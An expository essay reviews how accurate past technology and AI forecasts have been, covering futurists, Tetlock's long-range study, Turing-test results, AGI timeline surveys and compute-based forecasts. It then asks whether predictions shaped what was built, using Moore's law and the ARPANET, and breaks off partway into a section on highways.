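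For contrast, Luu looked at people with deep knowledge of a field. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine predictions about computing in 2004 and got about half right on a strict reading. In memos from the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, but he did it by betting against other people's extreme claims, and that method can almost never predict a big change. He also had some luck, as when he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline.

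This comparison is weak evidence, because Luu took the futurists from Wikipedia's list but chose the accurate forecasters from memory, knowing they had done well. Yegge also mostly predicted only five to ten years ahead. Good information was clearly not enough to make a forecast accurate, since Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had plenty of it when he said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

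### Why these scores teach so little

Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts hoping to learn how far ahead people can forecast. He concluded that most of them could not be used for this, and the most basic reason is that their wording is vague. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast gave a date for a central data store with "wide access". It came true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

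Precise forecasts can be hard to score too. A 1980 forecast said that the world's population would grow by 55 percent from 1975, to 6.35 billion in 2000. It grew by about 50 percent, to roughly 6.1 billion. A strict scorer would call the forecast wrong, although it was only about 4 percent too high. Sometimes the data needed to score a forecast are missing. Mullins's team could not find an exact count of the cities that had passed a million people by 2000, so it had to estimate whether the forecast of 400 was right.

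A second problem is that the forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for forecasts with probabilities, takes confidence into account. It is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener gave each of their innovations a 92 percent chance and 45 percent of them came true, their score was

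0.45 × (0.92 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.92 − 0)² = 0.47

The forecasters would have done much better by giving every forecast a 50 percent probability. If they had meant only to list interesting possibilities, their 45 correct forecasts would be respectable.

Even stated probabilities are hard to judge without a baseline, because a forecaster can reach almost any accuracy by choosing easy questions. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts, or ordinary educated people, to rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so we cannot know whether 45 percent was better than an informed guess. The same applies to the science fiction writers.

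Muehlhauser's other reasons concern how people made the forecasts. As far as he could tell, even the best-known long-range studies had no plan to check their results, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Almost none of the studies could show which methods had helped, because they did not randomly assign forecasters to methods. Finally, the forecasts may differ too much from today's. Karnofsky thinks this difference favors modern forecasters, who often train in calibration and state probabilities. Luu replies that adding a number to a weak argument does not strengthen it.

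### A test over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has come closest to avoiding these problems. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists for probabilities on precisely worded questions about world politics, some of which could not be settled until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

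The questions concerned things that change slowly. Forecasters gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The samples were small. The 1988 group had 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes.

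The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods, so lower numbers are better. The last column is the score for always forecasting the overall base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Specialists | Others | Always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups therefore beat the base rate on both subjects, but expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. When the nuclear specialists thought a country was more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others, so they were not simply predicting proliferation more often.

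The specialists kept their advantage over longer periods. Suppose we pick at random one country that became a declared nuclear power within 25 years and one that did not. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, specialists gave the higher probability to the right country about 97 percent of the time, and generalists about 89 percent. These results count against Tetlock's own earlier claim that nobody can forecast politics ten years ahead beyond the very obvious. Accuracy still fell with time, about two and a half times as fast for forecasts about borders as for those about nuclear weapons.

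The forecasters were also reasonably logical about how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most people gave higher estimates for longer periods, but the increase was smaller than this rule implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it.

Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about the result. They chose questions that would give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was relatively calm. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on very few events. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so they might have done better with more time.

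The study also illustrates a weakness of judging forecasters by their record. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the others put it at 13 percent. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. People who give a rare disaster a very low probability will usually score better until it happens, even if their estimate was too low.

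### Which predictions did best and worst

Forecasts about computing and communications have the best record. They were especially accurate in Albright's test, and Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. But not every prediction about computers was right. Five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were judged false by every one of Armstrong's volunteers who rated them, and all five concerned convincing virtual reality or three-dimensional projection. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil had been better at predicting software than hardware or biology.

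Predictions about space and the human body did much worse. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote in 1981 that there would be many space colonies by around 2010, with more under construction every year. Heinlein expected doctors to conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay. Kahn and Wiener's prediction of human hibernation also failed. In each case, the forecaster assumed that something physically possible would also become practical and worth paying for.

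The three science fiction writers were also better at predicting what technology could do than what people would do with it. Karnofsky's figures separate predictions about technological capabilities from those about technology's interaction with the economy or culture:

| Writer | Capabilities | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 41% | 19% |

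(Ambiguous cases are left out, and Asimov's 73 percent is only 11 of 15.)

Scientific American found the same weakness when it reviewed some of Asimov's 1964 forecasts. He had expected large solar power stations in the desert and a worldwide campaign for birth control. Politics and cost held these back more than engineering did. The magazine concluded that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. That may be true of science fiction writers, but Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts in general were as likely to be too late as too early.

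A forecaster who gets a trend right can still be wrong about its consequences. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper, and concluded that people would have many of them at home by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did, but did not realize that people with mobile phones would have little use for extra lines.

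## How accurate have predictions about AI been?

Researchers and futurists have been predicting human-level AI since before the field had a name. AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The most famous early predictions were that machines would match people within a few decades, which did not happen. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much AI would advance in the next few years.

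### Turing, Simon and the first deadlines

Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with 10^9 bits of storage could play it well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

Turing's guess about hardware was good. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of an ordinary personal computer in 2000. But no program met his standard in a careful test until about 25 years after the date he gave. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version of the game, with one conversation at a time. People judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for real humans. *Large Language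 Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's own format, with a person and a machine side by side.

| Program | How often questioners picked out the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 64% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 79% |

The character was a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Even without this character, GPT-4.5 met Turing's standard overall, though it narrowly missed it with the undergraduates in the study, who picked out the person 72 percent of the time. The standard is fairly low, since ELIZA, which follows simple rules, came within seven points of meeting it. Turing underestimated the storage needed, or at least the storage programmers would use. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters, at the usual 16 bits each, take up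 about 6,500 times as much space as he expected.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, set shorter deadlines. In 1957 he made four predictions for the next ten years, which he published in 1958 with his colleague Allen Newell. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* lists them: a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though not in a title match. Those two predictions took about forty years instead of ten. Whether the third came true is a matter of taste, and the fourth never did.

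Simon's best-known prediction is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do." Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it even over machines that do every job better. Simon's prediction about what machines would be able to do was wrong whether the twenty years began in 1960 or 1965.

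In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin designing better machines in 1978, causing an explosion of progress. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed any human mind in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his earlier date. Another much-quoted forecast from 1970, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, may have been invented. *Life* magazine quoted him as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but he denied saying it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald".

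Some of these pioneers believed that a program that mastered chess would capture the core of human thinking, so they thought little work would remain. Their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent expected it to take more than 50 years. Quoting only the boldest pioneers makes the field's early record look worse than it was. Muehlhauser also found that the next wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, so its collapse is weak evidence about how accurate forecasts of human-level AI are.

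### The study of 95 predictions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the first serious attempt to assess the whole record of AI predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* drew on a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular suspicions about AI forecasters. The first was that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected this idea because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death. The second was that forecasters always say AI is about twenty years away, which lets them seem relevant without risking their careers. They found weak support for this, since 34 percent of expert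 predictions and 39 percent of non-expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed had looked about equally far ahead. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

The comparison with amateurs was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, where the entry "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition rather than on a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for the particular prediction.

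The table shows how the forecasters differ by occupation. The first two columns are from Armstrong's own reanalysis, which Grace published. The last column is from a cleaned version of the data by AI Impacts (2015) and covers only predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
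| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The medians for futurists and others come from only six people each, but the groups still clearly differ. People working directly on AGI were much more optimistic than the rest of the field. That could reflect inside knowledge or a selection effect, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts also found that people surveyed gave dates about a decade later than similar people who volunteered predictions, probably because those with exciting views are keener to publish them.

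Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion that experts predict AI badly, for three sound reasons: experts still disagreed by decades, many of their predictions had already failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop good judgment without feedback, which nobody predicting AGI can get. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still repeats the original finding without mentioning the error.

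The other two findings are also weaker than they look. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the failed group could not include very long-range predictions. And always expecting AI in twenty years is not necessarily a bias. If AI depended on a breakthrough with a 3.4 percent chance of happening each year, the right forecast every year until it happened would be a 50 percent chance within the next twenty years.

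### Matching the brain's computing power

Some forecasters tried to replace intuition with a calculation. They estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second, then extended the trend in computer prices to predict when a computer that fast would be affordable.

Hans Moravec's 1998 version started from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. He estimated that it makes about a million detections ten times a second, and that a robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each one:

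10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed by scaling up from the part of the retina that processes images, which he put at 10^9 instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that tissue. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000, which gave 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

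In 1999, Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by 2019 and a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029.

Moravec's hardware forecast was accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10^14 operations a second. Kurzweil's forecast was too high. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 performed about 1.3 × 10^13 operations a second at standard precision, roughly 1,500 times fewer than he predicted. The forecasts differ largely because the two men made different estimates of the brain's computing power, which is still uncertain. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.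 Chip performance at a given price improves by about 40 percent a year, so this 10,000-fold range leaves the date when a chip at that price matches the brain uncertain by about 27 years.

Armstrong and Sotala called such forecasts "Moore's law hence AI" and objected that they work only if AI requires nothing but steady effort. If it also needs new ideas, the date depends on when somebody has them. Events since then have partly supported the hardware forecasters, because neural networks, long neglected, began to work well once computing was cheap enough. But the systems of 2026 also rely on later inventions such as the transformer, and Moravec's calculation gave no way to predict when those would arrive.

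Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is still open. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that this would happen, under rules that give each of three judges two hours with every contestant. That is a much harder test than a five-minute one like GPT-4.5 passed.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy improved on the older method by asking how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, instead of how much it would take to run one. She was forecasting "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the weight in her forecast went to estimates of the form

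training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

where an example is one attempt from which the system can learn. She assumed that the AI would need somewhat more computation per second than a brain, which she put at 10^15 operations. The middle term matters enormously. If the system has to work for an hour, rather than a second, before it finds out whether an attempt succeeded, training takes 3,600 times as much computation.

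Cotra combined several such estimates with two simpler ones. The upper bound was the computation that evolution used. The lowest estimate was the computation that one brain performs in about thirty years, which is 10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 operations. She then projected how much computation developers could afford each year and got a median date of about 2050.

AI developers passed the lifetime figure in 2022, and GPT-4 used about twenty times as much compute but did not transform the economy. This counts against the lifetime estimate in its simplest form, to which Cotra had given little weight. But her assumptions about algorithmic progress were too cautious. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, it had halved about every eight months.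 Over six years, the first rate reduces the compute needed about fivefold and the second about 500-fold.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. RAND's review cites an analysis in which models of this kind, updated with newer trend data, give a date of around 2030. The date has moved by twenty years without a change in method, so the original date depended heavily on inputs that nobody knew well.

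### Underestimating the next few years

Forecasts of test scores are much easier to grade than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI results on two tests. The best AI system at the time solved about 7 percent of MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57 percent and the best system scored 67.5 percent. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in the follow-up contest for 2023 underestimated progress again.

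The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts as participants. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

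| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results are poor, but the four mistakes were not independent. The same improvement in language models raised all the scores, so anyone who failed to foresee it was bound to get every question wrong.

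The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least thirty times as much as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

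In a 2025 survey of experts that RAND's review describes, a quarter put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 30 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 81 percent or more. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

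### Test scores and real-world effects in 2025

Forecasters did better when they had seen more of the recent trend. In a survey around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted what AI would do in 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed their answers a year later. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group was far more optimistic about AI than the public or even most AI researchers.

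| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
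| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2 percent to about 25 percent. People who answered before the announcement guessed much too low on average, and those who answered after it guessed slightly too high.

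Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of those ranges contained the answer, which is almost perfect calibration, although five questions are too few to show that it was skill. For revenue, only 58 percent of the ranges contained the answer.

Old data partly explains the revenue error. The $4.7 billion included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, from "medium" to "high". Forecasters had given this only a 30 percent chance.

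Forecasts of real-world effects were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from than they had for benchmarks. A benchmark also measures the same thing every year, while revenue depends on prices, competition and what customers find useful, and public concern depends on what else is in the news. It is hard to say from these results that forecasters generally overestimate AI's practical effects, since even people who were unusually enthusiastic about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

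### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted models that reason in steps, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. He underestimated progress at the negotiation game Diplomacy, expecting AI to match human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was among the top 10 percent of players in an online league by late 2022. He also expected censorship and AI-written propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, which has not happened in the form he described.

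The scenario is impressive for its time but hard to score. Much of it describes moods and trends without a measurable threshold, and readers can choose which details to count. People also remember it because it did well, and they have forgotten other scenarios from 2021.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues in April 2025, predicted scores of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 65 percent on OSWorld by the middle of that year. By the end of December the records were 80.9 and 72.6 percent, so developers had not reached the first predicted score and had reached the second late.

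In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding entirely in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario's publication. The AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 was 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, reaching the same point would take 35 months, until around March 2028. This estimate is rough because it assumes that later stages would be slowed as much as the first, and METR's time horizons grew faster in 2026 than before. RAND's review notes that Kokotajlo had by then moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Most other forecasters were still underestimating the pace of progress when *AI 2027* overestimated it.

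### How the dates for AGI have moved

Large surveys of AI researchers give more moderate forecasts than individual predictions do, but their results have also changed a great deal. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which was the first after ChatGPT's release.

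The 2016 survey also asked about smaller milestones, some of which can now be checked. The researchers expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay that would get good marks by 2026. ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022 or soon after. Their ten-year forecast was about four years too late, which makes it much more accurate than Simon's.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than any news does. The same surveys also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. The median answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, and the 2023 date was 69 years later than the answer about tasks. RAND's review attributes the gap to the fact that automating all labor also requires companies to adopt the technology. But the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job, so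 the two dates should be close together. Many researchers evidently gave quick impressions rather than worked-out forecasts.

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, revised their forecasts even more. Their median date for AGI, under a definition less demanding than most, was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. A forecaster who takes full account of the evidence should not be able to guess the direction of the next revision, because any expected change would already be in the forecast. When revisions go the same way for years, forecasters were probably reacting too slowly. They may instead have absorbed one very large surprise, the success of language models, in stages.

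Forecasters did not all change their dates in the same direction. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AGI "a decade away". Both dates were still earlier than almost any survey median from before 2023.

### Does skill at short forecasts carry over to AGI?

The basic difficulty, according to RAND's review, is that nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because no forecast that it will arrive by some future date has a generally accepted answer yet. Forecasters can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and still be badly wrong about an event that has never happened. There is also no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast, on this question. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but that comparison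 rests on four related results.

Two comparisons found no clear link between how accurately people predicted AI's near future and what they expected in the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the best short-term forecasters were about as worried as the rest. In the survey about 2025, people who expected AI to outdo human workers after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. Cotra came third of the 421 participants, but her success in predicting one year ahead doesn't show whether any of her dates for transformative AI was right.

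A date for AGI combines a forecast of progress with a judgment about how much progress is needed. Suppose two people agree that some measure of AI ability will double every year, but one thinks AGI needs ten times today's level and the other thinks it needs 10,000 times. The first expects AGI in a little over three years and the second in more than thirteen, yet their predictions for next year's results will be identical and therefore equally accurate. In a real example from Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about what benchmarks show, so forecasting the next result well would support neither of them.

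Good short-term forecasts are still somewhat useful. They can expose a bad model of progress, as they did for people who expected MATH scores to rise slowly, and they can show whether somebody responds quickly to evidence. Forecasts of practical effects should be more useful than forecasts of test scores, because they test whether benchmark gains lead to the changes people expect from AGI.

The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030 and includes several of that kind, such as the share of adults in the labor force in rich countries. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. It will be one of the first AGI forecasts with a clear answer, although that answer will depend on one person's judgment of what counts as AGI.

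## Have predictions shaped the infrastructure that was built?

Scoring past predictions assumes that they did not affect the outcome. That assumption is safe for weather forecasts, but some technology forecasts may be self-fulfilling because companies and governments sometimes build what forecasters describe.

A prediction can relate to what people later built in four ways, which differ in what would have happened without it.

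| Relation | What would have happened without the prediction |
|---|---|
| It caused the building | Nobody would have built the thing, or only much later or on a smaller scale |
| It coordinated the builders | They would have built it, but at different times or in ways that fitted together badly |
| It justified existing plans | They would have gone ahead and given another reason |
| It merely came first | Nothing would have changed |

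Nobody can rerun history to check whether a prediction shaped what was built, so the best available evidence is whether the builders knew of the prediction, whether their plans were older than it, and which they followed when the two differed.

### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law started as a description of a few chips. Mollick notes that the 1965 graph had five points, and that Moore based the last one on a chip his company had not yet released. Moore later said of his 1975 revision that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around it. The public heard of the law through two 1977 articles by Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore. Noyce reused a graph from which Moore had left out the chips of 1965 to 1968, because they were less complex than factories could have made them. Without those chips, the graph showed readers almost twenty years of unbroken growth.

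In Mollick's account, competition held chip companies to a pace of improvement before any industry plan did. Around 1980, memory makers were moving to chips that stored about 64,000 bits. Most American companies tried to use techniques they would need for the following generation, and ran into delays. In earlier years the whole industry would have been late, but Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years ahead, and by 1983 had three-quarters of world sales of this type of memory. From then on, a company lost customers if it fell behind the pace, and risked losing them if it tried to get far ahead.

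The chip industry began planning openly in the 1990s. A chipmaker cannot shrink transistors alone, because it needs new lenses, chemicals and machines from suppliers who take years to develop them. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association brought together engineers from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories to write a common schedule, which became the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined from 1998. The roadmaps set out how small the features on a chip should be in each of the next fifteen years or so, and which problems engineers had to solve first.

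Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could keep up the pace only if its suppliers did too, so Moore and his colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry and established the roadmaps. This account is hard to reconcile with Moore's memory of 1975, unless he was using the trend inside Intel well before other companies paid attention to it.

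Sources disagree about whether to call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* does. The sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, quoted in Hogan, Laser and Ongweso's *Introduction*, accept the phrase only with the qualification that the law came true "because actors took up the prophecy and acted accordingly". According to Mollick's history, the law stayed accurate partly because people revised it, which is another reason to be cautious about the phrase.

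Moore's law coordinated chipmakers through the roadmaps' shared targets, but it could not ensure that they met them. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at nearly 29 billion cycles a second in 2016. The fastest ordinary processors that year ran at only 4 to 5 billion, because faster ones would have overheated. The same companies also used the roadmaps to plan transistor size, and sometimes beat those targets. The 1994 edition scheduled features 0.18 micrometers wide for 2001, and the 1997 edition moved them up to 1999 because the industry was ahead of plan. The last edition appeared in 2016, when only a few companies could still afford the most advanced factories.

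### From the memex to the ARPANET

In a July 1945 article, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, described an imaginary desk called the memex. It would hold a person's books and letters on microfilm and let the owner link them into trails. Hong (2021), in *Technofutures in Stasis*, notes that Bush arguably never meant anyone to build it in that form. But Douglas Engelbart read the article as a young navy radar technician, and wrote to Bush in 1962 to say how much it had influenced him. Engelbart's laboratory in California later developed the computer mouse and an early system of linked documents. In 1969 it became the second site on the ARPANET, the military-funded research network from which the internet grew.

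The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had a more direct influence on the network. In a 1960 paper he imagined that within ten or fifteen years "thinking centers" would combine libraries with computers and be connected by fast lines. Two years later he took charge of computing research at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and began funding such work, including Engelbart's. In 1963 he sent the researchers a memo, addressed to the members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network", about how their machines might share programs and data. Licklider left in 1964, before anyone had designed a network. Robert Taylor, who admired his ideas, took over the office in 1966, obtained a million dollars and hired Lawrence Roberts to run the project. Roberts said a conversation with Licklider had drawn him to networking.

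Licklider's forecast, which helped bring about the ARPANET, is the strongest case here of a prediction that helped cause what it described, largely because he controlled a budget. But Taylor also had a practical motive for building the network. His Pentagon office had three terminals, each connected to a different distant computer, and he had to change seats to switch computers. In Britain, Donald Davies had independently designed a similar network. Something like the ARPANET would probably have appeared without Licklider, though perhaps years later.

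Bush's influence on Licklider was weaker than writers often suggest. Licklider dedicated his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future* to Bush, but admitted there that he had read Bush's memex article only after a colleague noticed it was missing from the references. He had absorbed the idea from people around him.

The ARPANET's planners were wrong about much of what it would be good for. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, they expected it to withstand faults and to use communication lines more efficiently. By 2001 the internet was still less reliable than the telephone network, and its lines were idle more of the time. Email, which the planners had not considered a necessary feature, was its most important use for two decades.

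A shared vision can also sustain a research program while its predicted date keeps slipping. Hong describes how Mark Weiser of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center won support in the 1990s for "ubiquitous computing", in which computers would become so common that people stopped noticing them. Weiser's 1990 grant proposal ended with the words "December, 1993. This work ends, the future begins." His 1994 proposal ended the same way but moved the date to the end of 1997. Only one of the center's devices for this purpose reached the market before he died in 1999, although much of what he described arrived later.

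### Highways and satellites

General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair in New York is a popular example of a prediction that shaped the country. The designer Norman Bel Geddes built a giant model of how America might look in 1960, with fourteen-lane motorways on which radio controls kept cars a safe distance apart. Millions of people saw it, and the United States later built a national system of highways.

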